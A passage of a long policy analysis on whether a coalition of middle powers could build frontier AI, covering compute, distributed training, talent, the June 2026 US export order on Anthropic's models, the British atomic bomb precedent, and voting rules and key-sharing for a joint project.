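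A joint project wouldn't own the gigafactories either. Private consortia will build and run them, and public bodies will buy time on them. Lockwood, describing an earlier version of the plan, noted that the consortia would have to cover all running costs, which gives them good reason to favour customers who pay well.

Their chips will mostly be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but the US government could still restrict exports. There is also no good substitute, since Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

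Private construction could make a bigger difference. Europe 2031 projects that AI data centers in Europe will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37% of the capacity in France. Canada has announced at least 3.6 gigawatts and South Korea 4. Leicht thinks a serious frontier project needs about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which would use 5–6 gigawatts. Middle powers should have several times that by 2031 if companies build what they've announced. But governments would still have to outbid or overrule the customers those data centers are meant for. Europe's share of world compute would also be back to about 5%, after a brief rise to 8%.

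### Training one model in several countries

If no single site is big enough, partners can train a model across several. Usually, each site gets a full copy of the model and a different part of the training data. At each step, every site calculates changes to the model's weights from its own data. The sites then average those changes and apply the result to every copy, so all the copies are identical when the next step starts.

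In the trillion-weight example, the changes take up two terabytes at two bytes each. If each step covers 60 million tokens, training on twenty trillion tokens takes about 333,000 steps, so each step of a hundred-day run lasts 26 seconds. Two sites need a connection of about 600 gigabits a second in each direction to exchange two terabytes in that time. That is hundreds of times faster than a good home connection, but a dedicated optical fibre can carry it.

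Delay matters less than bandwidth with this method. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre, which is trivial in a 26-second step. But if engineers split one copy of the model between distant sites, the chips must wait repeatedly for one another's partial results. If they waited 10,000 times in each step, the delays would add 100 seconds. Developers therefore try to keep each copy in one place.

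Sites can also work alone for longer before averaging their changes, as in DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. With 500 steps between exchanges, the same two sites would need only about 1.2 gigabits a second. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging can lose some of what each has learned, so the partners may have to train for longer to get an equally good model.

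American companies already train models across several data centers. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and Google did so for Gemini 2.5. Both companies controlled the data centers and the connections between them. Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in early 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/250 of the trillion-weight example.

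A coalition would do better than that because it could pay for dedicated fibre. It could also avoid much of the problem, since final runs take only a minority of research compute and many experiments fit at one site. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores, is also fairly easy to spread across sites. Distant sites can generate the attempts and send back text, which is far less data than changes to every weight.

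The distance between sites therefore looks manageable. Politics may be harder, because sharing a training run across countries adds to the risk of leaks, and one government could halt the run by withdrawing its site.

### What the talent statistic counts

Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues take this as evidence that middle powers could "call home" many of the best people. The list comes from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" in October 2025.

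The "or" makes the number much less impressive. A researcher who was born in Canada and has spent twenty years in California counts towards the 87, as does one from a country that would never be invited to join. The statistic doesn't show how many of the 87 already work in a middle power, so a government can't tell from it how many would have to move. When researchers are instead grouped by where they work, China and the United States rank highest, according to figures from The Economist in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

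Citations also tend to favour older academic work. A frontier project needs some people with excellent ideas, but many more who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together and notice when a training run is going wrong. Companies keep much of this knowledge secret, so a project can't learn it all from published papers.

Leicht would recruit mainly from the leading laboratories because their employees would bring these methods with them. He expects this to become harder as companies share less information between their own teams. His project would have about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff, at a total cost of about $65 billion over four years. The other technical staff would account for $40 billion of that, or over $3 million per person per year, because the project would have to replace the valuable shares they could earn elsewhere.

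These estimates are rough and partly inconsistent. Leicht allows $10 billion for the senior researchers, but his suggested pay of $5–8 million a year each comes to less than $5 billion. Some people would also accept less money to work on a public project they believed in, as the Blueprint suggests. But even if staff cost half what Leicht estimates, EFAI's initial funding of just over €1 billion would cover them for less than two months.

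### Companies with plenty of chips have fallen behind

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Meta used many of them to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, but it had also offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them industry-leading computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI described Meta as still spending heavily to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta lacked enough leading researchers. This explanation supports their emphasis on talent but also shows how hard talent is to buy.

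xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of its first large data center, and part of its second, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A company with far more compute than any public European project had decided that some of its chips were worth more to a competitor.

Anthropic is a more encouraging example for a coalition. Its cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025, and the two companies are now close rivals. A very good team can apparently reach the frontier without the biggest budget. But 40% of the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025 is still $6.4 billion.

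Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to a test case. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A European company can therefore train a very large model, but size alone doesn't put a model at the frontier. The best open models are Chinese and remain some months behind the best closed ones. The United States and China account for nearly all the frontier training compute in the Epoch data that Poleg charts.

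A developer can be only a few months behind the leader with far fewer resources. If training to a fixed level of performance gets about three times cheaper each year, as the estimate cited by Ho and colleagues implies, a follower in 2027 could match the $1.15 billion model of 2026 for about $360 million, while the leader spent $2.8 billion on its next model. The follower would be only a year behind, but it would need about eight times its training budget to train at the leader's scale. A small lag is therefore weak evidence that a slightly larger budget would close it.

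### AI that helps with AI research

AI agents could make up for some of a new project's missing staff. They can write code, run experiments and explain techniques that the project's researchers haven't used before. Leicht budgets $3 billion for renting foreign agents during the first eighteen months. But the leaders have agents too, and may use their best ones internally before selling them.

Suppose a leader's private agents triple the speed of its research, while the agents it rents to a follower double the follower's speed. A follower that starts twelve months of ordinary research behind will be twenty-four months behind after a year. If the follower's agents also tripled its speed, the gap would stay at twelve months of ordinary research, which would now take the leader four months to cover. Agents help a follower catch up only if they speed up its work more than the leader's. That could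 happen if most of what the follower needs is routine engineering or already public, but it is less likely once the follower has to make its own discoveries.

The supply of chips may eventually slow the leaders down. Epoch AI describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, after which they couldn't keep growing so much faster than everyone else. A coalition might narrow the gap at that point if it had already secured its own chips, since very few would be left to buy.

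### Could a new institution start in time?

If governments agreed on a project by mid-2027, which would be very fast, Leicht's two-year estimate would put its first frontier model in mid-2029. The project would have to rent or requisition chips at first, because few of its own data centers would be ready.

Whether that is soon enough depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasts differ by decades. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. The Blueprint cites many experts who in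 2025 expected superhuman general AI between 2030 and 2035.

If the AI Futures Project is right, a laboratory founded in 2027 will begin hiring just as its competitors begin automating their research. The governments behind it would get more from agreements and chips they could use that year. If the right date is 2050, they have time to build the gigafactories, train several disappointing models and learn from them. The choice is harder if the Blueprint's own range is right, because a project on Leicht's scale could arrive shortly before 2030, but one that waited for the gigafactories would only be starting its first large training run. EFAI already exists, so its members would save the most time by giving it far more money and first claim on the supercomputers they already have.

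## Would the leading country keep sharing?

Until another country reaches the frontier, most countries can use the best AI models only as long as the US government lets American companies supply them. In June 2026, it stopped one of those companies from doing so for eighteen days. This is the clearest recent test of whether the leading country would keep sharing, but it is limited evidence because Americans lost access too. The history of the atomic bomb is a better guide to what a lasting exclusion would look like.

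### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company thought the first version too dangerous to release publicly, so it gave access only to selected organisations that would use it for defence, through Project Glasswing. On June 2 it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

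A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model underneath. Fable 5 has strong safeguards that block dangerous requests, so Anthropic offered it to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the department acted because another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos.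 The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too.

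The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had first shared with officials. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including partners abroad.

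The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 didn't. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company was still working with the government to expand access to the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Australian security agencies had gained access to a preview only two weeks before the ban, and Information Age reported that Australia now had Fable but not Mythos. Techzine reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing and then learned during the ban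 that it could no longer have access. Even after the ban ended, allied defenders were still waiting for Anthropic and the US government to agree on who could have the stronger model.

### An export without a shipment

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

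The letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Britain and Japan aren't among those countries, but their citizens still needed a licence.

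Using a model remotely probably doesn't count as exporting it. A customer in Ottawa sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely isn't an export. A later bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it.

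Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might reply that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because someone with access to a model can ask it an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. But in a similar case, the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, a week before the department lifted the order.

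Even a victory in that case would not have protected allies securely, because the court would have been interpreting an American statute that Congress can rewrite.

### What the allies did

Canada's Mark Carney said that weekend that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Commission's response, reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), was milder than that of some European politicians. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026). Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts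 signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Pax Silica held its summit in Washington on June 25, while the order was still in force. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands all joined even though the United States was denying them its best models, and they didn't use their signatures as leverage.

Asked about the restrictions that day, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition is "built exactly on that understanding". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* also quotes Helberg as saying that releasing the most advanced models carefully would keep "friends and partners" from being attacked or compromised. Both answers imply that withholding a model from allies is compatible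 with the alliance and even benefits it. The Declaration's weak wording on access gives partners little basis to object.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, made the allies' most practical request. He told Axios in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that strategic partners should take part in the process so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". That would require Washington to consult them before it acts, a much smaller demand than a share in the model.

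### How much the order reveals

Allies had no say in the order, and apparently the American departments that manage alliances had no formal say either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter went through no interagency review. He said such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which do review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government's voluntary process for new models.

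Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time". An ally planning to run its hospitals or power grid on an American model has to assume that access could be withdrawn again.

But the episode is poor evidence that the United States would shut out its allies to get ahead of them. Americans lost access to Fable 5 for as long as everyone else did, and OpenAI's restricted release kept GPT-5.6 from most Americans too. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) finds it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were available.

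The Trump administration's feud with Anthropic may also have contributed. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Fortune (2026) described foreign customers as "collateral damage" in that dispute. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because allies have no influence over a dispute between Washington and Anthropic.

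The ban probably did little harm. A week into it, AI Frontiers argued that most work in Europe didn't need Anthropic's best models, that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available, and that a deal was likely. It was right about the deal, which it expected partly because the order also barred foreigners on Anthropic's staff from the models, and the company could hardly develop new models without those employees.

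Cyberdefence is the exception. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered defenders in partner countries. From June 26, some American institutions could again use Mythos 5 to search their systems for flaws, but foreign partners running similar software could not for at least a few days, a small example of the exclusion the allies fear.

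### How Britain lost the bomb

The closest precedent for a lasting exclusion is the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was practical and passed their findings to the Americans. Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn, but the British government hesitated because it was ahead at the time and worried that the Americans would not keep the work secret. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the responsible minister, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a dwindling asset. In January 1943 the Americans limited what they would share to information that Britain could use during the war.

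The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored the partnership. It contained the pledges Aschenbrenner admires about using the bomb, and it created a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to oversee the work. It also let the American president decide Britain's share of any postwar commercial benefits. British scientists went to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note promising full collaboration after the war until both governments agreed to end it.

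Both agreements were secret, even from Congress. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and his successors couldn't find the American copy of the 1944 note. In August 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it a crime to give any foreign country information about making atomic weapons. The act's sponsors mainly wanted civilian control of atomic energy and weren't trying to punish Britain. The arrest that spring of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had made secrecy more popular.

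Britain still had some leverage, because it was entitled to half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and the United States needed more. In January 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb and, for two years, its share of the ore. In return, the two countries would exchange technical information in a few areas, but not weapon design. Talks about a closer partnership collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British mission, confessed to spying.

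So Britain built a bomb by itself and tested it in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union's first test. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made the US government keener on scientific help from its allies. In 1958, Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress. Only Britain qualified, and the two countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons ever since.

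This history is discouraging for a coalition that relies on a president's promise, because the promise to Britain failed within three years of the signing even though no one in Washington had decided to betray Britain. A treaty that Congress had approved would have been much harder to forget, though a later Congress could still have overridden it. The history is more encouraging for countries that want their own model, since the US resumed sharing largely because Britain had proved it could manage alone.

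But Britain needed six years to build its own bomb, even though some of its scientists had helped design the first one. A bomb still deters attackers after a delay like that, but an AI model six years behind is nearly worthless, so a country that loses access to AI may not be able to recover by building its own.

Today's allies have one advantage over Britain. The United States had little use for British physicists once the bomb worked, but it needs foreign chips and chipmaking equipment every year. Whether that need is enough to keep it sharing depends on how long it could manage without those imports.

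### When shutting out partners pays

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why timing matters so much. Suppose that shutting out its partners gains the leading country 6 units a month, starting immediately, because it can keep its best models and all its chips for its own use. The partners retaliate by withholding supplies. This costs the leader 10 units a month, but only after its stocks run out. Let S be the number of months the stocks last, and T the number of months until the contest is settled, after which the partners can no longer hurt the leader. If the contest outlasts the stocks, the leader's net gain is

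6T − 10(T − S) = 10S − 4T.

Exclusion therefore benefits the leading country whenever the length of the contest (T) is less than 2.5 times how long stocks last (S). That threshold is 30 months if stocks last 12 months, and 7.5 months if they last 3.

| Length of contest | Leader's gain with 12 months of stocks | Leader's gain with 3 months of stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | +36 | +6 |
| 12 months | +72 | −18 |
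| 24 months | +24 | −66 |
| 36 months | −24 | −114 |

A halt to lithography sales, which might take most of a year to affect AI companies, is closer to the 12-month case. A halt to memory shipments is probably closer to the 3-month case, so it would deter the leader in more situations.

Faster AI progress weakens the alliance because it shortens the contest, while the leader's stocks last just as long. Suppose AI does much of the research, so a contest that would have taken 40 months now takes 20. If the leader has 12 months of stocks, excluding its partners would have left it 40 units worse off in the longer contest but leaves it 40 units better off in the shorter one. The partners' factories haven't changed, but their retaliation now takes effect too late to make exclusion a loss for the leader.

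Faster progress probably also makes exclusive access more valuable. If the monthly gain rises from 6 to 8, exclusion is worthwhile in any contest shorter than 60 months, and if it reaches 10, exclusion is always worthwhile. Winter-Levy and colleagues similarly expect American restrictions to become more aggressive if progress accelerates, as models develop military and cyber abilities far beyond those of Mythos and security agencies push to limit who can use them.

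The model assumes that partners will certainly retaliate, which favours them. If the leader thinks there is only an 80% chance of retaliation, its expected loss falls to 8 a month, and it gains from excluding them in a contest of up to 48 months. At 60% or less, it gains however long the contest lasts. Several allies joined Pax Silica in June, during the ban, which can't have raised Washington's estimate of the chance of retaliation.

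A short exclusion is even harder to deter, because the leader loses nothing if it restores access before its stocks run out and the partners then resume supplies. A threat to withhold machines or minerals would have made little difference to an order that lasted eighteen days.

Uncertainty helps the partners a little. With 12 months of stocks, a leader that drops its partners breaks even if it knows the contest will last 30 months. If it instead sees an equal chance of 6 months and 54 months, the average is still 30, but it can expect to lose 30 units, because it would lose more in a long contest than it would gain in a short one. A government that isn't sure AI is close to a decisive point therefore has some reason to keep its partners.

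The model omits several things that matter in practice, including reputation. A country that cuts off its partners will find it harder to sell them other technology or get their help in a later crisis. This strongly restrains a government that expects to need allies for decades, but only weakly if it expects AI to end that need.

The leading country could also lose talent if it stopped sharing. Its laboratories employ many foreigners, and an exclusion based on nationality applies to them too unless the government exempts them, as Lutnick did after two weeks. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry quoted by Kahn, expected the June order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. They would take their knowledge to the country the United States most wants to stay ahead of.

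Domestic politics can push the leading country toward sharing or away from it. American companies earn money abroad, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the heads of companies such as Nvidia and Adobe were pressing the administration to restore access. But in 1946 Congress, where Britain had no vote, excluded Britain from nuclear cooperation in response to American voters and spy scandals.

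The model also assumes that everyone can see exclusion. A leader can exclude partners more quietly, as in the earlier example of Norland, by letting its own laboratories use each new AI model for months before partners get it. Partners would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary safety testing, and they are unlikely to stop exporting memory chips over a delay that might be innocent. A bloc seems more likely to fail this way than through an open break, especially once the best use of a new AI model is building the next one.

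### Leaks to everyone else

A bloc can also lose its lead if its models leak to outsiders. Outsiders can get a model itself by stealing its weights, or by downloading them if a developer publishes them. They can also use distillation to copy the model's abilities into a model of their own.

A thief gets the complete model but not the know-how to train its successor, so the stolen model becomes less valuable as newer models are developed. The risk of theft grows with the number of copies. If each copy had a 3% chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others, a single copy would have about a 9% chance of being stolen over three years. If nine members each held a copy, the chance of at least one theft over the same period would be about 56%. A leak can also end the sharing. The Nunn May and Fuchs spy cases each gave Congress another reason to distrust Britain.

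Distillation transfers only part of what a model can do, but the copier needs only user accounts, not a break-in at a data center, and can open them in whichever member country checks customers least. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek use distillation on a large scale. Companies can make copying more difficult by detecting and blocking suspicious patterns of use, but stopping it altogether is much harder while a model has hundreds of millions of users.

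Open release is a legal and deliberate choice to publish a model's weights. A company that is behind its rivals may do this to win users, and a government may encourage it because it wants an alternative to closed American models. Countries outside the coalition then get the model on the same day as the members. The countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement promised to advance open models, so they have no common policy of keeping such models inside the group.

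Evidence from 2026 suggests the lead over outsiders is a matter of months. In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind the United States at the frontier. Anthropic investigated the report that had led to the June order and found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. As the ban ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*.

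The Kimi result is embarrassing for the government, which had cut off its allies over something a Chinese model could also do. But it doesn't show that Kimi is as capable as Mythos. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the reported bypass was minor, and by its account the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. A six-month gap could also grow much larger if AI speeds up research.

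Not all of China's AI progress comes from leakage, since China has excellent researchers of its own and the United States has chosen to sell it some chips. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, found it incredible that the government would export advanced chips to China while banning Britain from American models. A leading country that does both is treating its allies worse than it needs to, while treating the bloc's main rival better than it needs to.

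Leaks make it less tempting to exclude partners, because shutting out allies gains the leader little if a nearly equal AI model is available elsewhere. In the earlier model, cutting the monthly gain from 6 units to 2 means that exclusion benefits the leader only if the contest lasts less than 15 months, down from 30. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models will be an attractive backup for some purposes, particularly if their weights are public, because foreign users can then run them with relatively little risk. He added that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to make the administration reconsider. So leaks protect the allies only partly, and they do so by shrinking the shared lead.

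The risk of leaks gives the leading country a reason to delay sharing. If outsiders can copy much of a model within six months of its release, the surest way to keep a longer lead is to delay the release, which also makes allies wait. Storing copies of the weights in several countries makes theft easier, but keeping them all in one country makes it easier for that country to cut off its allies. Dividing the weights between members so that no single government could run or withhold the model alone might ease this trade-off, if engineers can make it work.

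## How membership, votes and access would be governed

Dividing a model's weights among the members is one way to stop the leading country from keeping the model for itself. The rules on who can join, who can expel a member, how votes work and who may use the models matter at least as much. Most of the proposals leave large parts of these rules unwritten.

Of the organizations comparable to such a coalition, CERN has the longest record. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member has one vote, and the members must agree unanimously to admit a new country. A two-thirds majority can remove a member that doesn't meet its obligations.

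| | Joining | Leaving or expulsion | Votes | Access | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that signs the treaty | Export controls on members that break the rules | No rule | Members share results that pass safety checks, but few researchers see the advanced work | Voting, withdrawal, how to divide the gains |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then countries and very large companies that buy equity | No rule for members | By equity, with two-thirds for major decisions | Members can buy frontier chips, but have no stated right to the best models | Expulsion, withdrawal, which shares count |
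| The Blueprint | Unnamed founders, plus looser research partners | No rule | No rule | Probably licences, perhaps scaled to contributions | Nearly everything, on purpose |
| Pax Silica | No written criteria | No rule | No votes | A promise to "endeavor" to provide it | Who counts as a trusted partner, and what one can demand |
| CERN | Unanimous consent | Two-thirds can expel; members may leave after seven years | One per country | Published results | How to handle secret work, which it doesn't do |

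CERN's rules suit an organisation with few secrets. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, so a physicist in a country that leaves can still read them. A frontier AI project would keep its best results secret, and access to them would depend on membership. It would also be hard to persuade the US government to accept CERN's rule of one vote per country. Under the plan in the paper Intelsat for AGI, the United States would provide 78% of the founders' money, but CERN's rule would give it one vote in nine.

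At CERN, a member that owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years automatically loses its vote. This rule would transfer well to an AI project, which could apply it to members that refuse an inspection. The other members would then not have to assemble a majority against the country that houses the chips, which may be impossible when votes are weighted by financial contribution.

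How quickly a coalition can cut off a partner also matters. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) recounts how CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia run until it expired, 33 months after the invasion. Russia was an observer, not a member, so this didn't test the rule on expulsion, but it shows how long an institution can take to end a relationship when its agreements run for five years at a time. If an AI project took 33 months to cut off a hostile partner, it would give that partner several generations of models.

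Abecassis and colleagues deliberately left gaps in the Blueprint to avoid pre-empting the founders' choices. They suggest only that members might contribute in proportion to their means, as at CERN, and that countries could take part at different levels. Hausenloy and colleagues propose export controls on members that break MAGIC's rules, but no procedure for imposing them. The controls would hurt a country that imports its chips much more than they would hurt the United States, whose companies design most of them.

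Governments have joined Pax Silica despite its thin rules. Before the EU joined, some member states wanted to know who would steer its participation, and some feared that Washington would try to divide them. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*, the European Commission reassured them that the Pax Silica Declaration was "not legally binding". The Commission expected access to advanced chips because of a separate EU–US statement from August 2025, and planned to ask Washington to confirm this.

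Because Pax Silica is non-binding, it fell outside the EU's procedure for international agreements, which in some fields requires the European Parliament's consent (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The EU could therefore join quickly, but it gained no commitments it could enforce.

### Who would win a vote in Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's Forethought plan has the most detailed voting rules of the AI proposals. It gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, or about 1.9% each if divided equally. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, meaning those that haven't attacked members or trained large models without permission. The remaining 23% is for later buyers. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies can buy shares but can't vote.

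The United States would win every ordinary vote alone, but major decisions need two-thirds (66.7%). If all the shares counted, the United States and its eight partners would have 67%, barely enough. If one partner stayed away, they would have 65.1% and would need another shareholder to vote with them.

Whether that is a real check on American power depends on which shares count, and the draft treaty leaves this unclear. Companies might buy the whole 23%. The countries in good standing might have no votes either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

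| Shares that count | Total points | US share of the vote | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 23 points for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |
| The founders' shares, plus 23 points bought by countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |

If companies bought all 23 points and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 points and could pass major decisions by itself. It might have that power from the first day, before anyone had bought the later shares. It would lose that power once countries bought just over one point, but it would still need only one friendly founder's vote until they had bought almost four.

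If the United States held two-thirds of the vote, it could make the major decisions alone. These include which company develops AGI, whether to release weights, and what limits to place on the model's values, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to any one country. They also include amendments to the treaty, so the United States could rewrite every other protection its partners had. At CERN, by contrast, an amendment to the convention takes effect only when every member has accepted it in writing.

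MacAskill's summary of the plan fixes most of this by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need five partners however many shares anyone had sold, and any four partners could block a decision even if they held only about 7.5% of the equity. The United States would keep its veto, because everyone else together has at most 48 of the 100 points.

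The draft treaty, which MacAskill calls a work in progress, omits this requirement, probably by oversight. Partners should care more about the requirement than about a few extra percentage points of equity, because without it they would need a third of the votes to block anything.

The original Intelsat had a simpler solution. According to Forethought, fourteen important decisions required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, so the United States could never pass them alone. On some questions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days, so a few countries couldn't cause a permanent deadlock. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. An AI project could similarly require five partners to agree at first and three after a short delay, at least for decisions that can't wait.

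MacAskill's list leaves out some of the decisions that would matter most. The United States could apparently decide alone when to start the next training run, how to divide the project's chips between research teams, and how low to set the limit on outside training. Deploying a model is a major decision, but it isn't clear whether deployment includes using the model for research inside the project. If it doesn't, the United States could use each new model for a year before its partners got it, as Norland did in the earlier example.

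In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a tighter restriction for a purely American project, in which Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, particularly on training new models and giving AI systems more permissions. If partners could add only two items to the list of major decisions, these two would be good choices.

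### Dividing the weights

Votes are useful only if the losing side complies. MacAskill therefore wants to encrypt the weights and divide control of them among the nine founders, so that at least six must agree to unlock a model.

Two terabytes of encrypted weights look like noise until they are decrypted with a key, which is a short secret number. The key is easier to divide than the weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests dividing it with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

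Suppose Norland, Estia and Velm want any two of them to be able to recover a key, which is the number 42. They draw a line that starts at 42 and rises by a random amount, say 5, at each step. Norland gets the line's height after one step (47), Estia gets its height after two (52), and Velm gets its height after three (57). Estia and Velm can work out that the line rises by 5 a step and follow it back to 42. Norland can't do this alone, because a line that passes through 47 could have started anywhere.

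To let any six of the nine founders recover the key together, the project would give each founder one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, just as a straight line takes two. The calculations would use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five founders who pooled their points would still learn nothing about the key.

This would largely solve the earlier problem of storing full copies in many countries, where nine copies had about a 56% chance of at least one theft over three years. If each of the nine members held one share of a key, with the same 3% annual risk of theft, a thief would need six shares, and the chance of that over the same period is about 1 in 30,000. This figure assumes that thefts are independent, and one flaw in common software could expose every share, but the risk should still be much lower than with full copies.

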